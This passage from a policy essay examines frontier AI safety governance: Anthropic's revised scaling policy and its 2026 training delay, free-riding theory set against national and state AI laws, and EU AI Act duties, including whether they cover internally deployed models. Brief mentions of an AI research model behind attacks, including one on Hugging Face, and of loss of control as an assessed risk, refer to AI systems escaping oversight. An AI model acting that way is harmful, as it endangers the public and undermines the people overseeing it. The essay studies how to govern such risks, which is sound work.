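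Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old commitment was always conditional. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. A broader clause in the second version covered any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong precautions and could weaken them if others didn't match them, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

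That change of starting point could matter a great deal. If two companies each stay strict until the other lapses, both can remain strict indefinitely, but if each waits for proof that the other is strict, both can remain lax indefinitely, even though neither wants to.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own policies. A pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled danger, and they doubt that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They wanted more promises that would burden Anthropic little and depend on nobody else, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

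Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He defends this partly on the grounds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He also thought sufficient regulation unlikely, and had previously proposed escape clauses for such promises, to apply when a rival that had made no such promise was about to build something more capable.

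Williams and Freund largely accept this. They think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would break, and that the new public risk reports, which cover some models used only internally, partly make up for the loss. The argument about incentives is a good reason to publish the risk assessment separately from the decision to pause, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic should wait for every competitor before promising more.

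### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI starts from its stated requirements and can lower them, as Anthropic did before 2026.

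The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe the safety of frontier AI as a global public good. Some precautions lose much of their social value unless every relevant developer takes them, so Google DeepMind recommends them to the industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Since February 2026, Anthropic's position has been closer to Google DeepMind's than to OpenAI's.

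OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its precautions in response to a single careless competitor, but only after a public announcement. Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer, and it would be harder to hold the company to it. The three companies agree on the underlying problem, which supports the view that racing affects safety processes, though each also has a commercial interest in staying free to relax its precautions.

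### The November 2026 training delay

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, doubted that the suggestion was sincere. He told Scientific American that Anthropic's Dario Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

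The six-week delay Amodei announced on 30 November is some evidence against that. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off frontier work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and kept its current models on sale. One aim of the delay was weight security, where the company had said nine months earlier that it could not promise the highest standards alone.

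It is uncertain how much Anthropic lost by the delay. If its lead over another American company was three months, six weeks would be half of it. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the essay appeared. One morning's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay from that of the rest of the essay, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected a serious loss.

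One reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Amodei's refusal to stop altogether. He argued that if AI had an 80 per cent chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and 60 per cent in anyone else's, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. That follows if the percentages are right, but every company that considers itself the most careful can reason the same way, and at most one of them can be correct.

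Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the six-week delay would barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the effect at a median of two to three days, and added that this was probably a slight underestimate. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and a run that starts in January can make up much of the lost time by using those improvements.

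Anthropic also announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company continues it throughout a period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

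All these figures measure when a capability arrives, but the delay had other aims. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or better aligned, the risk falls even if the capability arrives on the same day. The two-to-three-day estimate also leaves out any effect on other companies or the law.

The example Anthropic sets by delaying pretraining could easily have a larger effect than the delay itself. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and Lifland expects such a law to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's example made the law five percentage points more likely, the expected delay would be about three days, as much as the pretraining delay achieves directly.

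One company's safety practices have influenced others before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks in their rules. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a delay, and the companies that adopted frameworks kept the freedom to revise them.

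OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed that developers move together, by committing not to cross common limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help but that developers could game the measure. After Anthropic's slowdown in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

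Setting an example also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. A company has the most influence when it is ahead, but being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety. The safety improvements don't justify the faster race if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate.

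Lifland would go much further than Anthropic did. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than any American lead, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and puts more weight on slowing down at home.

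## Do governments in fact behave as free riders?

Unlike the leading developers, governments don't publish how other countries' behaviour affects their own safety rules, so anyone looking for free-riding has to infer it from what governments do.

The theory predicts that a government with a national champion will resist rules that burden it, while a government with no frontier developer will favour strict rules, because foreigners will pay for them. Among the jurisdictions that would have to pay, small ones should do least, because they bear the smallest share of the harm. Up to December 2026, governments have protected champions much as predicted. But governments without a champion have often been lax too, and some small jurisdictions have done more than large ones.

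### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's draft AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

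*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links the French reversal to Mistral, a Paris start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party. O warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Germany had a smaller contender in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that also lobbied against the rules and announced a large investment from German industry in November 2023.

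This is close to a natural experiment. France's share of any global harm was the same in 2023 as in 2022, but by 2023 it had a company that would have to pay for the precautions. France's position changed in the direction the theory predicts.

Other details fit the free-rider explanation less well. Italy signed the paper even though it had no company comparable to Mistral. The negotiators had also been discussing a version that put the heaviest duties on only the most powerful models, which at the time were American. A free-riding government that wanted to protect a small domestic developer should have welcomed that version, since it would have restrained OpenAI and spared Mistral. The three governments opposed it too, perhaps because Mistral hoped to build such models itself. Their opposition looks more like concern for Mistral's future than an attempt to benefit from strictness abroad.

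This would count as free-riding only if applying the rules to Mistral would have benefited the world on balance, which is also doubtful. Mistral's models in 2023 were well behind the leading American ones, so exempting them may have increased global risk very little.

The three governments mostly lost. The final Act sets duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, and covers American companies that offer models in Europe. Most of the member states that accepted this had no frontier developer to protect.

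### Countries without a champion

Sweden has no frontier developer either, so the theory predicts that it would support the Act. But in 2025 its prime minister called for a pause in the rollout. This may have had little to do with safety processes, because the Act also covers many ordinary products, and Swedish companies that use AI would have to comply with those parts. Still, it shows that a country can have reasons to resist AI rules even if it has no frontier developer.

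Britain is a more complicated case because it hosts Google DeepMind. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. Kraus notes that the government kept delaying its bill in 2025 but published an action plan on AI's opportunities. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" and indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

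A free rider would ask for rules everywhere before adopting them at home. So would a government in an assurance game, meaning one that is willing to be strict once others are. A British government with neither motive might still doubt that a bill would achieve much, since Google could move DeepMind's riskiest work to California, and most frontier developers would be outside Britain's reach anyway.

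Britain has paid for some safety work that benefits everyone. In 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, now the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models that American companies build. A country determined to free-ride would have left those tests to the Americans, but a selfish government could easily justify the spending. Britain produces about 3 per cent of world output, so if harm is proportional to output, the £100 million pays for itself once it prevents about £3.3 billion of expected harm worldwide, which is less than one serious cyberattack could cost.

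### The G20's light-touch principles

US diplomacy in September 2026 is harder to explain as free riding, because a free rider should want other countries to be strict. Before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every member had endorsed the resulting principles. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) called the agreement a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

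The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) are milder than the headlines. They don't mention AI by name and contain no clause against new regulators. Ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to aim new regulation at gaps in existing law, and to consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. The principles are non-binding and leave members free to make their own policies. A government could sign them and still pass a law on sandboxes, arguing that no existing law deals with escaped models.

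Free-riding can explain part of the American position. Most G20 members have no frontier developer, so their rules would apply mostly to American companies. If a foreign rule would cost an American developer 10 and spare the United States 8 in harm, a selfish American government would oppose it, as it would the same rule at home. American companies would also benefit from avoiding a patchwork of national laws, which Lancieri calls fragmentation.

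That explanation fails for China, whose rules mainly bind its own developers. If American officials had believed the danger was large and wanted a free ride, they would be expected to ask China for more regulation. As China's military rival, the United States also had reason to welcome a slowdown by Chinese developers. Instead, American officials sought China's signature on the same light-touch text. Four weeks later, in the White House Accord, the administration asked American companies for stricter safety processes. That September it was promoting light rules abroad and more precautions at home, while a free rider would want the opposite.

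The other members' signatures are weak evidence about their motives. Signing had almost no downside for them, whereas refusing could have provoked American retaliation. Kraus describes a February 2025 order in which Trump planned tariffs and other countermeasures against foreign measures, such as digital taxes, that harm American companies. Brazil or Indonesia might want strict rules for OpenAI and still decide not to fight over this document.

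### California, New York and Illinois

California has about half a per cent of the world's people and just under 4 per cent of its output. If harm followed output, California would bear less than 1 of the 24 units in the example, while strict rules would cost 10. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. On these numbers California should be one of the laxest places in the world, but in September 2025 it enacted SB 53, one of the first laws anywhere on the safety processes of frontier developers.

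California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the security of model weights and the dangers of internal deployment. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and Illinois has since passed its own law.

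California and New York adopted their rules partly because the rules cost little, and even a free rider would take inexpensive precautions. SB 53 doesn't specify how secure a developer's sandboxes must be or when training must stop, and the leading companies had already published safety frameworks. Both states stopped well short of expensive requirements. In 2024, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and could have made them liable for catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's governor secured changes to the RAISE Act before signing it, including a tenfold cut in the maximum fines.

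If this defence counts every rule that passes as cheap and every rule that fails as expensive, no state's behaviour could disprove the theory. To test it, someone would have to estimate a rule's cost before the vote, and nobody appears to have done that for SB 53 well enough to settle the question.

Another explanation is that a state does not bear the whole cost of its rules, because some of it falls on shareholders elsewhere. Google's, for example, live all over the world. Suppose strict rules cost a developer 10 and spare California 0.9 in harm. Even if California considered only its own residents, it would still adopt the rules if those residents bore less than 9 per cent of the cost. Their share is probably much higher, because so many of the developer's employees live in California and pay state income tax. But no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in New York or Illinois,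 so most of the cost of those states' laws falls on Californians and on investors elsewhere. Their laws are therefore easier to explain than California's, and they support the prediction that places without a leading developer of their own will favour strict rules for companies based elsewhere.

The theory also treats a government as if it added up its residents' gains and losses, but legislators need votes and attention. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, both ran for Congress in 2026. A politician can win credit for confronting a danger even if most of the people at risk live abroad.

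After the incidents of summer 2026, the sponsors of the three laws went further and asked all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not propose that any state order a slowdown alone, which is consistent with the idea that jurisdictions act alone on measures that burden them little but seek partners for more burdensome ones. But they called for the framework because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they did not mention free-riding.

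### Disbelief, lobbying and military rivalry

A government that doubts the danger will be lax regardless of what other countries are doing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that focusing policy on "speculative risks" inhibits competition and entrenches established companies. He also rejected global governance of AI and announced a National Champions Initiative to connect partner countries' companies with American technology (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). An official who feared accidents and hoped to free-ride would be unlikely to help more countries build up AI companies, unless he was confident that none of them would reach the frontier.

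One passage fits free-riding better. Kratsios wanted national legislation that protects children, respects intellectual property and safeguards American workers, families and communities. These protections all address domestic harms, which are exactly the ones a free-riding government would regulate while neglecting harms that fall mostly on foreigners. But a government would also choose this list if it believed only in familiar harms or was responding to voters' complaints.

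Officials may find it convenient not to believe in a danger that is expensive to prevent, so it is hard to judge whether such speeches are sincere. Their actions after an accident are better evidence. Kratsios spoke five months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the administration signed its accord with the companies ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. This suggests that some officials had underestimated the danger, although the accord required so little that a free rider could have signed it too.

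A government that free-rides spares its own people a burden, whereas lobbying can lead it to serve a developer instead. If a government refused rules whose benefits at home alone justified them, it would be failing its own country, perhaps because the developer had paid for a campaign and the public had not noticed. AI companies and their investors do try to influence these decisions. After the RAISE Act passed New York's legislature, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target.

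For extinction risk, lobbying and disbelief in the risk explain lax American rules better than free-riding does, since the United States has enough to lose to justify strict rules on its own. Free-riding remains a reasonable explanation for lax rules on smaller harms, and for lax rules in countries with fewer people to protect.

Military rivalry also matters in Washington. Kraus recalls that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to highly capable AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model two months later, a prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A government that fears falling behind a military rival might refuse to slow its developers even if every accident would happen at home. But rivalry with China explains little about Italy in 2023 or Sweden in 2025, where the main worry was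 that Europe would fall behind economically.

### The same dispute about climate policy

Climate policy researchers have debated these explanations for longer and with more data. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for free-riding weak relative to the theory's influence. They reasoned that if free-riding governed climate policy, countries would match each other's efforts and do nothing without a treaty to restrain free riders. In their account, governments acted even without such a treaty, and adopted or dropped climate policies largely regardless of what other countries were doing.

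Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict within each country explains governments' climate policies better than free-riding does. A carbon tax hurts coal companies and their workers and helps makers of wind turbines, and policy depends on which side has more power. When a new government repeals a carbon tax, it is usually rewarding its supporters and would have done so regardless of China's emissions that year.

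Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. They have a point. In the three-country example, A stays lax whatever B and C do, and governments that can choose any level of strictness still adopt some precautions without a treaty. These models therefore predict that free-riding governments will adopt weak policies independently of one another. Aklin and Mildenberger responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They are right about the narrower complaint in that title, because showing that a test was badly chosen does not provide evidence for the theory.

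A better test compares countries with different populations. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, showed that if countries differ only in population and each looks after only its own people, their carbon prices would be proportional to their populations. The United States has 33 times as many people as Sweden, so under these assumptions its carbon price would be 33 times as high.

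| Country | Population in 2020 | Price the theory predicts, relative to Sweden's | Actual average carbon price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | 33 times | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | about 13 times | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | 1 | $67.40 |

Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price. They still found none when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or dropped the many countries with no carbon price. Among countries that had a price, they also found none after allowing for income, fossil fuel use, quality of government and expected climate damage.

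This is the strongest evidence against free-riding as the main cause of lax climate policy. It isn't conclusive, because carbon prices don't capture subsidies and other rules on emissions, and because European countries set part of their prices together. A country like Sweden may also care about people abroad. Schmidt and colleagues show that a government that cares equally about everyone in the world would set the same carbon price whatever its country's size. If damage accelerates as emissions rise and other governments are selfish, it would set a higher price than would be needed if every government cooperated. Similar concern for people elsewhere could explain California's willingness to act before others on AI.

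Sweden's small population gives it a tiny share of the harm from both climate change and AI accidents, but it charges one of the world's highest carbon prices and asked for a pause in Europe's AI rules. This contrast is hard to explain by Sweden's share of the harm. Domestic politics could explain it, because they can differ between the two issues.

### Pollution in shared rivers

Free-riding does occur, however, and the economist Hilary Sigman has measured it in rivers. The incentive is unusually clear there because water flows one way, so when a town just upstream of a border pays for sewage works, people in the next country get the cleaner water.

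In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), Sigman used United Nations monitoring data to compare pollution in rivers that countries share with pollution in rivers within one country. One measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen bacteria use to break down sewage and other waste. According to a companion paper, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (2002), 291 United Nations stations reported this measure, 96 of them on rivers that cross or form a border. Sigman concluded that free-riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. But the estimates changed when the analysis allowed each country its own baseline level of pollution, so some of the apparent free-riding could reflect other differences between countries.

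A later study of American states, *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman 2004), dealt with this problem better. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal government sets standards but can authorise states to issue and enforce permits. States took over this work in different years, so the study could compare water quality at the same place before and after the state upstream took control. It used data from 501 stations between 1973 and 1995 and measured water quality with an index of five common pollutants.

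Water quality was 4 per cent lower downstream of states that ran their own programmes, a drop of a little over two points on an index that averaged about 60. Sigman estimated the downstream damage at about $17 million a year. Where a river formed the border, quality was 6 per cent lower if at least one of the two states ran its own programme, but that result was less reliable.

These effects are modest, and they arose among states that shared a government and a set of standards but had a lot of freedom in applying those standards. Permits for sewage works of similar size could differ by several orders of magnitude, and in 1995 states carried out 81 per cent of inspections. Arkansas refused to impose some federal limits on sewage works because it thought them too strict, and federal officials thought it unrealistic to take the programme back. Anyone who compared only the states' laws would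 have missed the free-riding. A study of governments' AI laws could miss it in the same way, because two countries can have identical rules on weight security and very different numbers of inspectors.

Countries seem to free-ride with dams as well. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found more major dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, and some evidence that water treaties and international financing reduce the problem. Sigman's work on trade found that countries outside the European Union polluted shared rivers less when they traded more with the neighbour downstream. Doubling the trade was associated with roughly 10 per cent less pollution at monitoring stations below the border, though the result was not very robust.

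### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nobody can repeat the river study for AI because no monitoring network measures how much danger each developer creates in other countries. But the explanations predict different reactions to the same events.

| Reason for lax rules | Attitude to strict rules for foreign developers | If rivals prove that they are strict | If strong new evidence of danger appears |
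|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Wants them | Stays lax | Stays lax unless its own share of harm now exceeds the cost |
| Disbelief | Has little interest in them | Stays lax | Tightens |
| Company lobbying | Wants them if the home company is exempt | May tighten slightly, as the company would lose less business | Tightens if public pressure outweighs the company's |
| Military rivalry | Wants them for its rival | Tightens, unless it hopes to win | Tightens if the rival does too |

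The payment a government would require to accept strict rules would be especially informative. In the original example, a free-riding A accepts them for just over 2, because they cost it 10 but spare it 8 in harm. A government that saw no danger would want more than 10. In real negotiations, a government that believes in the danger may pretend not to in order to be paid more. But if the United States or China turned down an offer that covered most of the cost, free-riding would be a poor explanation.

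Official cost-benefit studies could provide direct evidence of free riding. In Trump's first term, federal agencies estimated the cost of carbon emissions by counting only damage within the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2020 that the resulting figures were about seven times lower than earlier ones that counted damage worldwide. Ignoring damage to other countries is how a free rider reasons, and agencies used the lower figures to justify weaker rules. If a government did a similar calculation for AI, accepting that the danger was large but leaving out harm to foreigners, that would be much better evidence than a speech about innovation.

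Changes in who bears the cost of strict rules are also useful evidence, as they were when Mistral was founded in France. If a frontier developer moved its headquarters from California to Texas, and California's legislators then became more supportive of strict rules while Texas's became less supportive, beliefs about the danger would be an unlikely cause. Free-riding and lobbying could each still explain the shift, and telling them apart would require knowing whether the rules benefited the state as a whole.

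Britain could reveal its motive by passing its AI bill now, with a clause that brought the strictest duties into force once the United States and other countries with frontier developers adopted equivalents. A government in an assurance game would lose little by this, but a free rider would lose the chance to benefit from other countries' rules without adopting its own. The clause might do little to persuade voters elsewhere. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large carbon-emitting countries and found that a foreign government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional.

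## Can a large market impose safety processes on foreign developers?

A country with no frontier developer can impose safety processes on foreign developers if it has enough customers. It can refuse to admit a model unless the developer followed those processes while building it, whether or not the developer's own government requires them. The European Union does this through its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

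### When the threat works

Suppose a fourth country, D, has no developer but buys from the one in A. Each lax developer still causes harm of 24, which now falls equally on four countries, so each bears 6. Strict rules still cost 10, and the developer pays all of it. D announces that it will admit models only from strict developers.

A's developer complies with D's strict rules if it earns more than 10 in D. If it earns between 4 and 10, it would rather leave D than pay to comply, but A's government would rather it stayed and complied, because strict rules also spare A 6 of harm. D's demand can therefore give a free-riding government a reason to regulate even when it doesn't give the developer enough reason to comply. If the developer earns less than 4, neither it nor its government has a reason to change.

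Unlike a limit on pesticide residues, turning away A's model would not protect D from the harm. The developer could carry on carelessly at home, so D would still bear its 6 of harm, and its people would lose a useful product. The developer may therefore doubt that D would carry out the threat.

D may also ask for too much, because it doesn't pay for precautions in A. Suppose a rule would cost the developer 30 and prevent 24 of harm worldwide, and D's market is worth 35 to the developer. The developer would comply and D would gain 6, but the world would lose 6 overall. In practice, D's own customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices or later releases, so its government has a reason to ask for less.

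### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. The main duties come from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and the European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a foreign developer they work like this:

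1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much computation it will use. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it notifies the Commission within two weeks.
2. Throughout the model's life, it assesses and reduces systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. It must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave.
3. It protects the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.
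4. It appoints a representative inside the EU before it offers the model there.
5. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Many of these duties are process standards. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main pretraining run, long before the model is ready to sell. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but good safeguards do not exempt it from the duties.

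Article 55 of the EU AI Act concerns risks "at Union level", so on its face the law counts only Europe's share of the harm. That affects how much precaution officials can justify, but any precaution they obtain against a global harm also protects people outside Europe.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

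A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards for each, and estimates when the company's models will exceed the highest level reached so far. The company runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before the model goes on sale in Europe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

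The company reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if an accident gives it reason to think the framework is inadequate. Incidents and near misses involving other companies' similar models also count, so the break-in at Hugging Face could have obliged OpenAI's competitors to re-examine their own practices.

Signatories to the Code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which the White House Accord's four layers of control do not require. This promise is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026. But each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, which makes the promise much easier to keep.

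The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories:

| Developer | Safety and security chapter | Transparency and copyright chapters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Refused | Refused |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Meta complained that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025), but it was willing to sign the White House Accord a year later. Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less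 scrutiny and smaller fines.

A company's signature on the Code is weak evidence that Europe changed the company's behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it may have required little extra work from them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models that are not yet on sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

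A week before those powers began, the EU amended the Act, delaying most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place and widened the AI Office's powers (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

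The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports no fines or withdrawals resulting from these questions.

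### Does the Act cover models that are never sold?

The research model behind most of the July attacks was never meant for customers, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model. Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

The case against covering models used only inside a company starts from the Act's distinction between models and systems, which are models together with the software and tools that let them do things. The Act applies to systems that a company sells or puts into service, including for its own use. It applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. In ordinary language, a company doesn't place a model on the market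 by letting its own engineers use it.

Pistillo replies that engineers rarely use a model outside a larger system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU AI Act, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission took this to mean that the exception does not cover such models. Any other reading would be odd, because the Act could then cover a company's internal use of weaker models but not of its strongest.

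The Act also exempts AI made solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that this includes AI that helps build better AI. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower. The EU's law on chemicals has a similar exemption, limited to small-scale work under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model that speeds up work on the company's next product would not.

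The arguments for coverage seem stronger for models that staff use every day, and the Commission has accepted part of them. These arguments have two weaknesses. Recitals can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The Act also requires some connection with Europe, such as staff in a European office who use the system or its output. A developer might avoid that connection by keeping its most capable model on American computers for American staff.

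The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for the next product might qualify, depending on what "essential" means. The law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025) that the guidelines don't significantly explain the duties during development, although the Commission had said an explanation would come. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively (European Commission's *General FAQ*). California's SB 53 avoids this ambiguity by mentioning internal use explicitly.

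Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act arguably does not cover research and testing before a model goes into internal use, so OpenAI's hacking test could be exempt as far as the research model is concerned. But the test also involved GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the duties cover the whole life of any model on the European market. The Act could also apply to the research model if it came from the same main pretraining run as a product on sale in Europe, because the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one such run as the same model.

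### Checking a process from Brussels

Even if the Court decided that the Act covers all internal use, officials in Brussels would still have to find out what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco. The powers in the Commission's guidelines let them ask questions and test a model, but not visit the developer's offices. Testing the model would not show whether its developer had ignored an alert.

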